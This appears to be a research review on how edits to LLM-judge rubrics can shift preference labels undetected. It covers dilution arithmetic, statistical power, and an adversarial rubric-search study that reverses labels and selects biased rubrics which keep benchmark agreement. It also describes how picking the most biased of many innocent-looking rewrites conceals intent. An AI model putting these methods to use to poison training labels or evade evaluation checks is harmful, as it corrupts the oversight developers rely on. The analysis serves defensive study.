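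Judges can also react to text that contains no rule. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date, the four smaller judges each flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of their verdicts. Jitter could account for many of these flips, but 35 of the 43 went from safe to unsafe, which suggests that the official-looking additions made the policy seem stricter. So if labels shift after somebody adds a clause, the clause's meaning may be only part of the cause.

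These weaknesses also vary with the policy. Under a second policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to the most sensitive, with 6.1% of its verdicts flipping above jitter, while Claude Haiku's figure fell to 0.5%. Any two judges mostly flipped on different records, so testing a clause on one judge would show little about which labels it would flip with another.

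### Reversing a criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge followed its criteria much less often. The researchers used HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which clinicians had written specific criteria. They sampled 1,000 conversations with answers from two small models, Gemma and Llama, and had a third model, Mistral-7B, rewrite criteria to mean the reverse. A single judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then decided whether the same answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one. The researchers expected the verdict to change every time, but it changed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

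Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "violated" both times, which accounted for 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs. Both verdicts can be correct. For example, if one criterion requires the answer to recommend a blood test and the reversed version requires it to advise against one, an answer that never mentions blood tests fails both. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the rewritten criteria by hand to confirm that the meaning was reversed, but that doesn't guarantee that every answer satisfies exactly one of the two. The low figures may therefore understate how often the judge obeyed the criteria.

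Randomness could have the opposite effect. The researchers ran the models at temperature 1, which makes their output more variable, and did not report how often verdicts changed between identical runs. They counted any change of verdict as the correct response to a reversed criterion, so a judge whose verdicts changed at random would have scored some successes.

They also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. Averaged over the two possible verdicts, its accuracy was 80% for Gemma's answers and 82% for Llama's, where guessing would give 50%. This could be because some criteria are harder to satisfy, but it could also be because the judge reacts partly to how a criterion is worded. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as violated.

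### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that Qwen2.5-7B was a poor judge of these answers in general. In another experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that satisfied it and one that violated it. Qwen identified which was which in 37.7% of 493 pairs and reversed them in 17.8%. Some of Mistral's answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but a judge that often can't distinguish two opposite answers will probably also have trouble applying two opposite criteria.

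Small models can learn to follow unfamiliar rules better. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to check inputs against policies that the user supplies at run time. It tested them on policies from categories left out of training and scored them with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. The weaker model's score rose from 26.8 to 64.5. The stronger one reached 90.0 on easy combinations of input and policy but 63.5 on hard ones, where difficulty reflects disagreement among several model verdicts. A judge like this would probably recognise that the paracetamol question is about doses and be less reliable on the vitamin D one.

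The tasks also differ in what the judge has to do. A judge can follow an instruction to lean towards "safe" by labelling doubtful cases "safe" more often. Following a reversed criterion requires it to check the answer again for something new. The dose clause is probably between the two, because the judge must identify the subject and the referral, but both are usually plain from the text.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers interpreted the figures. Claude Haiku changed 32.0% of its verdicts under the lenient policy, and Qwen changed 32.2% of its verdicts on Llama's answers. The first result counts as a success because nearly any number of flips is acceptable if they go the right way, and the second as a failure because the target was 100%. The weak judge and the imperfect reversals probably explain most of the rest, but this is partly a guess because nobody ran the same judge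 on both tasks.

### A better judge is easier to steer

Better judges may not solve the problem, because a judge that follows rubrics more faithfully will also follow a bad clause more faithfully. Given GPT-5.6-sol's stability under rewording, a clause would have much the same effect however its author phrased it. A stronger judge would offer protection only if it also resisted bad clauses, perhaps by checking what purpose they served. None of these experiments tested for such resistance.

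None of these studies measured a clause limited to one subject, either. Weng and colleagues changed the threshold for all six kinds of violation at once, and they list domain-specific exceptions among the cases their results don't cover. In the other experiments on rules and criteria, the judge considered one rule or criterion at a time, so it didn't have to weigh that one against general criteria.

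All these judges also assessed one response or record at a time, while a preference label compares two. If a lenient policy makes both responses acceptable, the better one may still win, leaving the label unchanged. The dose clause acts on a difference between the responses, so it could flip the label even if the judge considered both acceptable. So neither the 32% to 71% range nor the lower figures from HealthBench estimate how many dose labels the clause would flip.

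A judge that follows a narrow clause only some of the time could still bias the labels. Suppose a training set contains 600 pairs in which a good direct answer about a dose is paired with a bare referral, and the judge follows the clause in only one pair out of six. That gives 100 labels favouring the referral. The clause never favours the direct answer, so it flips no labels the other way to offset them.

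## Why does overall agreement barely change?

Even if a judge applies the dose clause every time, overall agreement may barely change, because few pairs in a typical benchmark are about medicine doses.

### The dilution formula

Let $s$ be the share of benchmark pairs that are on the clause's topic, $a_T$ the judge's agreement on those pairs and $a_O$ its agreement on all the others. Overall agreement is the weighted average

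$$\mathrm{Agr}=s\,a_T+(1-s)\,a_O.$$

The developer uses the same pairs before and after the edit, so $s$ stays fixed. Subtracting the old value from the new one gives

$$\Delta\mathrm{Agr}=s\,\Delta a_T+(1-s)\,\Delta a_O.$$

The first term is the change inside the topic, multiplied by the topic's share. The second is spillover, meaning any change the edit causes on other topics.

Suppose 10 pairs (1%) in a 1,000-pair benchmark are about medicine doses, and the clause cuts agreement on those pairs from 75% to 40%. If nothing else changes, three or four verdicts flip and overall agreement falls by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35 points, for example from 72% to 71.65%.

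The clause's effect on overall agreement is well within the normal margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a right-or-wrong score as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which measures how much the score would typically vary between random samples of $n$ items. At 72% agreement on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.72\times0.28/1000}$, or about 1.4 points, which is four times the effect of the clause.

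*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) describes the same problem in a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The model was measured by AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who didn't. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The overall AUC was still high because 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set already had a drain.

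A more recent case is closer in size to the dose example. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used clustering to search for groups of images on which a skin-lesion classifier did poorly. It found a group of 738 images, about 1.1% of the 68,496-image test set, on which the classifier was right only 5% of the time. By the dilution formula, getting every one of those images right would have raised overall accuracy by only about one point. Breaking the results down by recorded attributes, such as the patient's age and sex, didn't reveal a gap this large.

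Neither of these failures came from an edit. A developer who has just changed a rubric is in a better position because they can compare the new rubric with the old one.

### How many pairs would reveal the fall?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change that really happened. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For these targets, Miller's sample-size formula comes down to

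$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the change to be detected and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two scores on a single item. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With $\delta=0.0035$, the formula becomes $n=640{,}000\times V$, so the answer depends on how noisy the comparison is.

| Comparison | $\delta$ | $V$ | Pairs needed |
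|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples for the two rubrics | 0.0035 | 0.4032 | about 258,000 per group |
| Same pairs, perfectly repeatable judge | 0.0035 | 0.0055 | about 3,500 |
| Same pairs, 5% jitter | 0.0035 | 0.0555 | about 35,500 |
| Separate samples of dose pairs only | 0.35 | 0.4275 | 28 per group |

The first row applies when a developer tests the old rubric on one set of pairs and the new rubric on another. Each group contributes a variance of 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. Using 71.65% for the second group adds only about 1,000 pairs. Few benchmarks come close to this size. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed published scores for nine language models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

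A developer can remove most of the noise by running both rubrics on the same pairs, because a pair that gets the same verdict twice adds nothing to the difference. We can estimate how many verdicts change by assuming that being right about a dose pair under the seed rubric doesn't predict being right under the new one. Of every 1,000 benchmark pairs, ten are about doses, and the judge was right on an average of 7.5 of them under the seed rubric. Under the new rubric, it gets 60% of those wrong, which is 4.5 pairs. It also gets 40% of the other 2.5 right, which is one pair. So 5.5 verdicts change per 1,000, with a net loss of 3.5 correct verdicts. This makes $V$ about 0.0055 and the required number of pairs about 3,500.

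The standard test for this kind of data is McNemar's test, which compares the number of verdicts that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. A sample of 3,500 pairs would contain about 35 dose pairs and 19 changed verdicts, so the result would depend on very few cases. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the exact conditional version has considerably less power than the ordinary one, so it would need a larger sample.

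Jitter makes the fall much harder to detect. At 5%, a rate within the range Weng and colleagues measured, jitter adds 50 changed verdicts per 1,000 to the 5.5 that the clause causes. The number of pairs needed to detect the fall rises to about 35,500. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, the test would give a significant result only about 8% of the time, compared with 5% if the clause had no effect.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that a paired comparison could reliably detect on each of nine language test sets. Only the largest set, with 390,965 items, could detect a difference as small as 0.35 points. A set of 1,725 items could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.62 points.

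Running the judge several times on each pair and averaging the results would reduce the number of pairs needed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons of language models, the noise from a model's own varying answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. The dose example is an extreme case, since jitter accounts for nine tenths of $V$. Ten runs per rubric would cut jitter's contribution to $V$ from 0.05 to 0.005 and the number of pairs needed to about 6,700. The judge would have to produce about 134,000 verdicts instead of 71,000, but the developer would need far fewer reference labels, which are usually the expensive part if people write them. If the judge answers without reasoning first, the developer could instead use the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, as Miller also suggests. This takes less computation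 and removes the jitter altogether.

The change is easier to detect when every pair is about doses, as the last row of the table shows. Agreement then falls by 35 points, the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.4275, and 28 pairs per group are enough, though the formula is only approximate for such small samples. The required number of pairs is inversely proportional to the square of $\delta$, so diluting an effect a hundredfold raises the requirement roughly ten thousandfold.

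### When a larger benchmark doesn't help

A developer with enough money could label 35,500 pairs, but in three situations overall agreement would not reveal the clause's effect, however many pairs the developer labeled.

One reason is that the topic may be absent from the benchmark. Then $s=0$, and the drop in agreement on that topic has no effect on the overall score. Ding and colleagues keep the benchmark and the target domain separate by design, but a topic can also be missing by chance. If one question in 1,000 is about doses, a random benchmark of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none. A larger random sample would make this less likely, unless its source leaves out medicine.

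A benchmark can also cover the topic without detecting the clause's effect. If both responses in all ten dose pairs include a referral, the clause probably won't change which response the judge prefers in any of them. The assistant in training might write bare referrals much more often than the models that wrote the benchmark's responses.

Another problem is that developers may accept a small loss of agreement in return for a clearer or shorter rubric. The definition of rubric-induced preference drift in Ding and colleagues allows for this with a tolerance $\epsilon$. For a topic share $s$, an edit without spillover passes if its loss inside the topic is no more than $\epsilon/s$. With a tolerance of half a point and a topic share of 1%, agreement on the topic can fall by 50 points. With a tolerance of one point and the same share, the judge could go from entirely right to entirely wrong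 on doses and still pass. Losses can also add up if the developer compares each new rubric only with the previous one. Ten edits that each lower agreement by 0.35 points would all pass, but together they would lower it by 3.5 points.

The third situation is probably the most common in practice, because people often make several changes to a rubric at once. Suppose the dose clause arrives along with a clarification that makes the judge more accurate on other subjects. The two effects cancel when

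$$\Delta a_O=\frac{s\,|\Delta a_T|}{1-s}=\frac{0.0035}{0.99}\approx0.0035.$$

So the clarification only has to correct three or four verdicts among the 990 pairs on other subjects to keep overall agreement unchanged. If it corrects more, overall agreement rises, and the developer has a reason to adopt the whole edit. Ding and colleagues found rewritten rubrics that did better than the seed rubric on the benchmark but worse on the target domain.

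Software updates often have mixed effects like this. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) measured how replacing one OpenAI model with another affected prompts for detecting toxic comments. One update raised a prompt's accuracy by 7.7 points, but 1.8% of the predictions that had been correct became wrong. New errors could also be concentrated in one kind of content. In a set of GitHub discussions, 90% of the new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data.

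An overall score can stay the same even when many individual answers change. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the images. Those differences were presumably scattered, whereas a topic-specific clause shifts labels on one subject in one direction. The overall score can't distinguish between the two. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *CASPER* that, in tests of systems built on language models, a change in overall performance is too coarse to show which behaviours an update has damaged.

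If the developer tested each sentence of the edit separately, the clarification would no longer mask the clause's effect. But the developer would again have to detect a 0.35-point fall despite the noise described above.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that the pairs are independent, that the reference labels are sound, and that the clause affects only its own topic, but any of these assumptions can be wrong.

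Pairs are not independent if, for example, a benchmark includes several pairs of responses to the same prompt. A clause that flips the label on one of them will tend to flip the others, so ten dose pairs from two prompts contain less information than ten from ten prompts. Miller shows that this effect can be large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when every question was treated as independent and 1.34 after correcting for the grouping. A threefold increase in standard error means that about nine times as many pairs are needed for the same precision, because the number needed grows with the square of the standard error.

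Errors in the reference labels shrink the measured fall. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, a judge that is right with probability $a$ matches them with probability $e+(1-2e)a$, so the measured change in agreement is the change in $a$ multiplied by $1-2e$. With 20% of labels wrong, the 35-point fall on dose pairs is measured as 21 points, and the overall fall of 0.35 points as 0.21. The number of pairs required with 5% jitter then rises from about 35,500 to about 98,700. Non-random errors can be worse, for example if the annotators also favoured referrals.

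Some subjects may not have a single correct label. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks for judges of software work by how much the human raters agreed. The share of items with low agreement ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the benchmark and the criterion. For nearly half of the commit messages (programmers' short descriptions of a change), the six raters' scores were at least two points apart on a 0-to-4 scale. Researchers usually combine such ratings into one label. If people are evenly split on a topic, their labels are close to random, and the judge's agreement with them will stay near 50% whatever rubric it uses.

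Spillover to other subjects can make the clause easier or harder to notice. Those subjects make up 99% of the benchmark, so a change of about 0.35 points there affects overall agreement as much as the 35-point fall on doses. Suppose that adding the dose clause also flipped 3.5% of verdicts beyond jitter, about as many as equivalent rewrites did for two of Weng and colleagues' judges, and that right and wrong verdicts were equally likely to flip. At 72% agreement, more verdicts would go from right to wrong than the reverse, and agreement would fall by 3.5% × (0.72 − 0.28), or about 1.5 points. The true loss would probably be smaller, since judges are more likely to flip on close calls, where they are less often right. Even so, the spillover could easily lower agreement more than the clause's intended effect does, so a clause that spills over is more likely to be noticed on a benchmark than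 one that judges apply only to doses.

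## Can a search over rubric wordings find biased versions that keep agreement?

A search can find such versions, at least when the target domain is a whole dataset. Ding and colleagues used software to rewrite rubrics repeatedly and found versions that stayed within a point of the seed rubric on a benchmark, or beat it, while agreement on other data fell by 5 to 28 percentage points. Those rubrics consist mostly of general rules, not clauses about one subject, and the experiments don't show how often similar damage would happen by accident.

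### What counts as drift

An edit from $R$ to $R'$ causes rubric-induced preference drift if it meets two conditions. Agreement on the target domain has to fall by more than a margin $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(R'; D_{\text{target}}) < \mathrm{Agr}(R; D_{\text{target}})-\tau.$$

Agreement on the benchmark must not fall by more than the tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(R'; D_{\text{bench}})-\mathrm{Agr}(R; D_{\text{bench}})\ge-\epsilon.$$

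The definition only requires that some positive $\tau$ and some small $\epsilon$ exist, so strictly, a fall of a tenth of a point on the target domain would count. The size of the fall is therefore more informative than whether an edit meets the definition.

Ding and colleagues call this drift directional, meaning only that verdicts move away from the reference labels. A judge that started choosing at random on the target domain would meet both conditions, but it wouldn't show targeted label bias, because its labels wouldn't favour any one kind of response.

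The search looks for the rubric with the lowest agreement on the target domain among those that meet the benchmark condition:

$$\min_{R'}\ \mathrm{Agr}(R'; D_{\text{target}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Agr}(R'; D_{\text{bench}})\ge \mathrm{Agr}(R; D_{\text{bench}})-\epsilon.$$

### Scoring, filtering and rewriting

The editor in this scenario has labelled samples from both domains, while the developer who approves the edit checks only the benchmark. For each combination of benchmark and target, Ding and colleagues drew three sets of 1,000 response pairs from each domain. They used one set for the search, one for choosing the final rubric and one for testing it. The judge was Qwen3-14B at temperature 0 with reasoning mode off, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the rubrics.

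The search starts with 12 rewritten rubrics and runs for four rounds. In each round the judge applies every candidate to a random fifth of the search data (200 benchmark pairs and 200 target pairs). The program discards candidates whose benchmark agreement is more than 5 points below the seed rubric's. This cutoff is loose because the standard error on 200 pairs is about 3 points, and a stricter one would discard many good candidates by chance. The program then keeps up to ten of the remaining candidates, choosing those with the lowest target agreement.

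DeepSeek-V3 then rewrites each of these four times, using examples presented to it as judge errors. The benchmark examples are real errors, but the target examples are pairs the judge got right, shown with the opposite verdict marked as correct, so DeepSeek-V3 lowers target agreement when it tries to fix them.

After the last round, the researchers tested up to 30 candidates on the second set of data. They dropped those that did worse than the seed rubric on the benchmark and picked the one with the lowest target agreement. With these settings, a full search takes roughly 125,000 verdicts from a 14-billion-parameter model. A small team could easily run this, and the researchers ran all their experiments on two GPUs.

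### Results with the original judge

Two of the four main settings concern helpfulness and use UltraFeedback as the benchmark. Their targets are real-world questions and creative writing requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' responses. The other two concern harmlessness and use three public datasets: PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB and Anthropic's hh-rlhf. Each setting's name lists the benchmark first and the target second. The table shows agreement on the test data.

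| Setting | Benchmark, seed | Benchmark, after search | Target, seed | Target, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 0.728 | 0.732 | 0.619 | 0.524 |
| Ultra-Creative | 0.728 | 0.721 | 0.591 | 0.545 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 0.686 | 0.706 | 0.826 | 0.547 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 0.674 | 0.691 | 0.698 | 0.627 |

The most striking case is SafeRLHF-RMB, where benchmark agreement rose by 2 points while target agreement fell by 27.9 points. The rise in benchmark agreement would have given a developer a reason to adopt the new rubric. The fall of 4.6 points on Ultra-Creative is much less certain, because it is only about twice the standard error of a difference between two independent samples of 1,000 pairs.

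In three of the four settings, the judge's target agreement ended up between 52% and 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The judge probably wasn't choosing at random, though, because its benchmark agreement was still 71% to 73% with the same rubrics, and those rubrics also lowered target agreement when other judges used them.

How much target agreement falls depends heavily on which dataset is the target. When Ding and colleagues swapped the roles in SafeRLHF-RMB, making RMB the benchmark and SafeRLHF the target, benchmark agreement rose by 3.9 points and target agreement fell by only 1.6. In two other settings, target agreement fell by 3.9 and 3.2 points. The median fall across all seven settings is 4.6 points, so the 27.9-point fall is an outlier.

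The benchmark and target differ in who labeled them as well as in subject. An AI rater labeled UltraFeedback and users labeled Chatbot Arena, and they may judge the same kind of answer differently. A rubric that matches the AI rater's labels better and the users' labels worse would count as drift even if both datasets covered the same topics.

### Other judges

An editor may not have access to the developer's judge, so Ding and colleagues tested the rubrics they had found with Qwen3-14B, unchanged, on Gemma-3-27B-it and DeepSeek-V3. Target agreement fell in all eight combinations of judge and setting, by 2.1 to 21.7 points. Benchmark agreement fell in three of the eight, by at most 1.5 points. On SafeRLHF-RMB, Gemma's benchmark agreement rose by 8.5 points while its target agreement fell by 21.7.

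Unbiased rubrics can also transfer between judges. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) optimised rubrics for judging writing and found that rubrics tuned for one judge worked for another if both judges were strong enough. If a rubric's useful effects transfer, its harmful effects presumably do too.

The researchers then repeated the search with a different source judge, Gemma-3-12B-it, and tested the resulting rubrics on three judges. They describe the harmlessness results as weaker and more mixed, but this is partly because they measured the absolute gap between benchmark and target agreement in this experiment. On SafeRLHF-RMB, target agreement starts higher than benchmark agreement, so a large fall in target agreement can shrink the gap.

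| Setting | Judge | Change in target agreement (points) | Change in gap, ignoring sign (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF-RMB | Gemma-3-12B-it | −12.6 | −4.7 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | Gemma-3-27B-it | −21.0 | −19.8 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | DeepSeek-V3 | −4.2 | −3.0 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | Gemma-3-12B-it | −7.6 | +10.8 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | Gemma-3-27B-it | −7.3 | +8.6 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek-V3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

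Target agreement fell in all six rows. Gemma-3-27B-it lost 21 points on SafeRLHF-RMB, even though the attack seems to have failed there for all three judges by the gap measure. Target agreement also fell by 3.9 to 8.9 points in all six combinations for the helpfulness settings.

The results for DeepSeek-V3 on harmlessness are weak. Its 1.1-point fall on Anthropic-SafeRLHF means very little, because its score on that setting's benchmark under the unchanged seed rubric varied by more than that between the two sets of experiments, from 71.2% in the first to 73.5% in the second. So the drift seems to transfer well between the two Gemma models and less reliably to DeepSeek, at least on harmlessness.

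### What selection alone can do

Ding and colleagues compared their search with simpler methods. In Random Search, DeepSeek-V3 wrote new rubrics from general guidelines without seeing how they performed. In Few-Shot, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the seed rubric using the same kinds of examples as the full search, including the reversed ones, but without the repeated rounds. TextGrad is an existing prompt optimiser that makes revisions using feedback on small batches of examples. The table shows how far target agreement fell with Qwen3-14B, in percentage points.

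| Setting | Random Search | Few-Shot | TextGrad | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Ultra-Creative | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 2.4 | 23.9 | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 2.1 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 7.1 |

Ding and colleagues report in their appendix that every method, including Random Search, chose its final rubric by the same rule as the full search. Random Search could try up to 30 randomly written candidates, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest target agreement among those that held up on the benchmark. They take the Random Search column as evidence that drift can emerge without optimising in an adversarial direction. Because of this selection, though, the column doesn't show that almost any rewriting lowers agreement on other data.

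Choosing the lowest-scoring of 30 rewrites can easily produce drops of this size. Suppose that rewriting a rubric leaves target agreement unchanged on average, but individual rewrites vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and measuring each one on 1,000 pairs adds 1.5 points of noise. The lowest-scoring of 30 candidates will then be about 3.3 points below the seed rubric on fresh data. The observed drops range from 2.1 to 4.7 points, so the Random Search results are consistent with the average rewrite not lowering target agreement.

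An editor who can't write a biased rubric on purpose could still ask a model for 30 harmless-looking versions and submit the most biased one. Nobody reading the 30 versions would find evidence of intent in any of them, because the intent affected only which one the editor submitted.

But rubrics chosen this way transfer poorly to other judges. With Gemma-3-27B-it and DeepSeek-V3, the Random Search rubrics raised target agreement in three of the eight combinations, although the paper says that all the refined rubrics lowered it. The rubrics from the full search lowered it in all eight. Selection seems to depend more on how one particular judge behaves, whereas rewriting from reversed examples adds something to the text that other judges also follow.

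The largest result also depends on those examples. On SafeRLHF-RMB, selection alone caused a drop of 2.4 points and Few-Shot caused a drop of 23.9, most of the full search's 27.9-point drop. The later rounds added 4 points to the drop and reversed the Few-Shot rubric's 1.9-point loss on the benchmark.

A better test of accidental drift would be a search that uses no data from the target domain. The current version of the study includes a comparison method called Overfit, which runs the same rounds of scoring and rewriting but optimises only for the benchmark. According to the method's description, the search uses no target data, but according to the general description of the experiments, all methods choose their final rubric using validation data from both domains, again by lowest target agreement.

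Both statements can be true if "during the search" excludes the final choice. Overfit would then show how much drift an adversary can get by choosing among honest attempts. If the final choice instead depends on benchmark agreement alone, Overfit shows what an honest developer should expect. Any fall reported for Overfit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule applied.

*When Rubrics Backfire*, an abstract from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, reports the same maximum fall of 27.9 points but doesn't mention an attack. It says that drift "can arise from seemingly natural, criterion-preserving rubric refinements". The refinements do look natural, but the 27.9-point fall came from reversing labels and choosing the final rubric with the lowest target agreement. Ordinary refinement involves neither step, so the result may not extend to ordinary work.

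### What the biased rubrics contain

Ding and colleagues published the four rubrics that their search selected. The two for helpfulness mainly reward brevity. Both drop depth, creativity and level of detail from the seed rubric's list of factors. Their criteria are instruction compliance, accuracy, helpfulness, and clarity and conciseness. Both also count unrequested additions as a fault and favour the more concise response in a near-tie.

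The seed rubric has an instruction that the judge should not let length influence its decision. The new rubrics have a warning against favouring longer responses but none against favouring shorter ones. This makes the rule one-sided, but the change is easy to miss because the rule still reads like a precaution against bias.

Both rubrics would affect answers on any subject, so neither is a topic-specific clause, though both contain some narrower rules. Under the Ultra-Real rubric, a direct answer is best for simple requests, and invented details such as conference names, bill numbers and code functions are a serious flaw unless the user asked for them. The judge using the Ultra-Creative rubric must not assume that a task calls for detailed creativity unless the instruction states this. On creative writing requests, that rule could penalise much of what users like.

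Brevity may explain only part of the fall in agreement. The researchers also published a helpfulness rubric, found by Random Search, that they describe as having a strong impact. It instead rewards depth, additional context and completeness, and it leaves out the seed rubric's warnings about length and the order of responses. If rubrics that favour short answers and rubrics that favour full ones can both lower agreement with Chatbot Arena users, some of the fall may come from disturbing a balance that the seed rubric happened to get roughly right.

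The harmlessness rubrics contain more conditions. Under the one for SafeRLHF-RMB, which caused the 27.9-point fall, the judge first decides whether the user's intent is harmful or benign. If it is benign or fictional, the judge prefers the more accurate and helpful response and gives no automatic credit for a refusal. If it is harmful, the judge prefers a plain refusal to any response that engages with the subject, even one that explains why the request is wrong or suggests a lawful alternative.

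The seed rubric has no such division. It also gives credit for steering the user towards something safer, and the new rule reverses that credit for harmful requests. If RMB's reference labels tend to favour refusals with an explanation over bare ones, this one reversal could explain much of the fall. Under another rule, the judge chooses arbitrarily between two equally detailed harmful responses, which would push agreement on those pairs towards 50%.

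These rules are conditional, like the dose clause, but they depend on the user's intent and apply to a large share of a harmlessness dataset rather than one prompt in a hundred.

The rubric for Anthropic-SafeRLHF favours refusals and vague answers more broadly and treats an evasive response as safer if it reduces the risk of misuse. It also contains the only rule in the four rubrics that is really about one subject, which is requests for harmful generalisations about groups of people. Under this rule, a refusal to generalise is safest, and if neither response refuses, the less specific one is safer. But the judge should not mark a response down just for naming geographic regions if the other response makes an equally harmful claim in vaguer terms.

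That last qualification reads like a patch for one or two examples that DeepSeek-V3 happened to see. Nobody asked for a clause about regions, which suggests that automatic rewriting can produce topic-specific clauses on its own by adding wording in response to individual examples.

The broad preferences for brevity and for not engaging apply to far more pairs than these narrow rules do, so they are the more likely cause of the drift in at least three of the four settings. But the published experiments don't include an ablation that removes one rule at a time and measures agreement again, so the contribution of any single rule is unknown. The separate rules for harmful and benign intent in the SafeRLHF-RMB rubric would be the most interesting to remove first.

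### Has anyone searched for a clause about one topic?

As of November 2026, no published study appears to have searched for a rubric edit aimed at a single topic. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of rubrics, has a separate section on security threats. The only work that section cites on harmful rubric edits is the drift study. The survey also mentions work on how judges react to rewording, but that work was not aimed at shifting labels on chosen content.

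Later studies have looked at related problems. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) also treats rubrics as an attack surface, but the attacker writes the answer and doesn't change the rubric. It tests whether model-written rubrics reward a confident answer when the evidence doesn't allow one. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in a judge's prompt. Examples that mostly showed acceptances raised the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, making it more lenient in general rather than on one subject. An equal skew towards rejection had no clear effect.

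A search for a single-topic clause would probably be easier in one respect. In Ding and colleagues' helpfulness settings, the benchmark and the target both contain general questions, so the search had to find some quality on which the two sets of labels differ. A clause that names its topic already separates the target from the benchmark, as long as the benchmark has few or no questions on that topic.

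Such an edit may not require a search. Someone who wants the judge to favour referrals on dose questions can write a sentence saying so. Automated search is more useful to someone who wants lower agreement but has no particular sentence in mind, or who wants wording that affects benchmark results less. The search would also need some labelled pairs on the topic, though a few dozen would be enough to show an effect as large as the 35-point fall in the dose example.

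### Drift without intent

Ordinary rubric optimisation uses nearly the same method as the drift study. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a judge in agreement with human ratings after deployment. In one of its methods, a strong model writes twelve candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one. The system tests all twelve and the current rubric on the same small batch of examples and keeps the best. Unlike the drift study, this procedure does not select for harm, but it has no safeguard against harm on content outside the batch.

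The batches can be very small. In the researchers' experiments, optimisation runs at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 in a stream of 500 conversation turns. By default, each pass writes new rubrics from the latest feedback and tests them on the examples that the previous pass used for writing, so the pass at turn 50 has at most 20 test examples. If one turn in a hundred is about some topic, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 is about it. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that revisions which fix known failures can cause new ones in cases the judge used to handle well.

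*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several such accidents from months of running automated prompt optimisation on contracts, compliance documents and code. One closely resembles the reversed labels in the drift study. A bug in the software that loaded human feedback marked some non-compliant contract clauses as compliant. When the model reviewing the contracts correctly flagged an agreement for lacking mandatory tax clauses, the system counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the model's prompt.

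That prompt belonged to the reviewing model rather than a judge, but the same bug in a judge's reference labels could have the same effect. The score improved, and the damage was confined to one subject. Nobody intended the damage, because a software default reversed the labels, whereas the researchers in the drift study reversed them on purpose.

Wahi also gives an example of a judge tuned on too little data. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge gave exactly the same score as the reference on 80% of them, but on the full set of 54 it did so for 51.9%. If the 15 are among the 54, the judge matched the reference on only about 41% of the others. The comparison is imperfect because senior engineers scored the 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their scores labelled the remaining 39.

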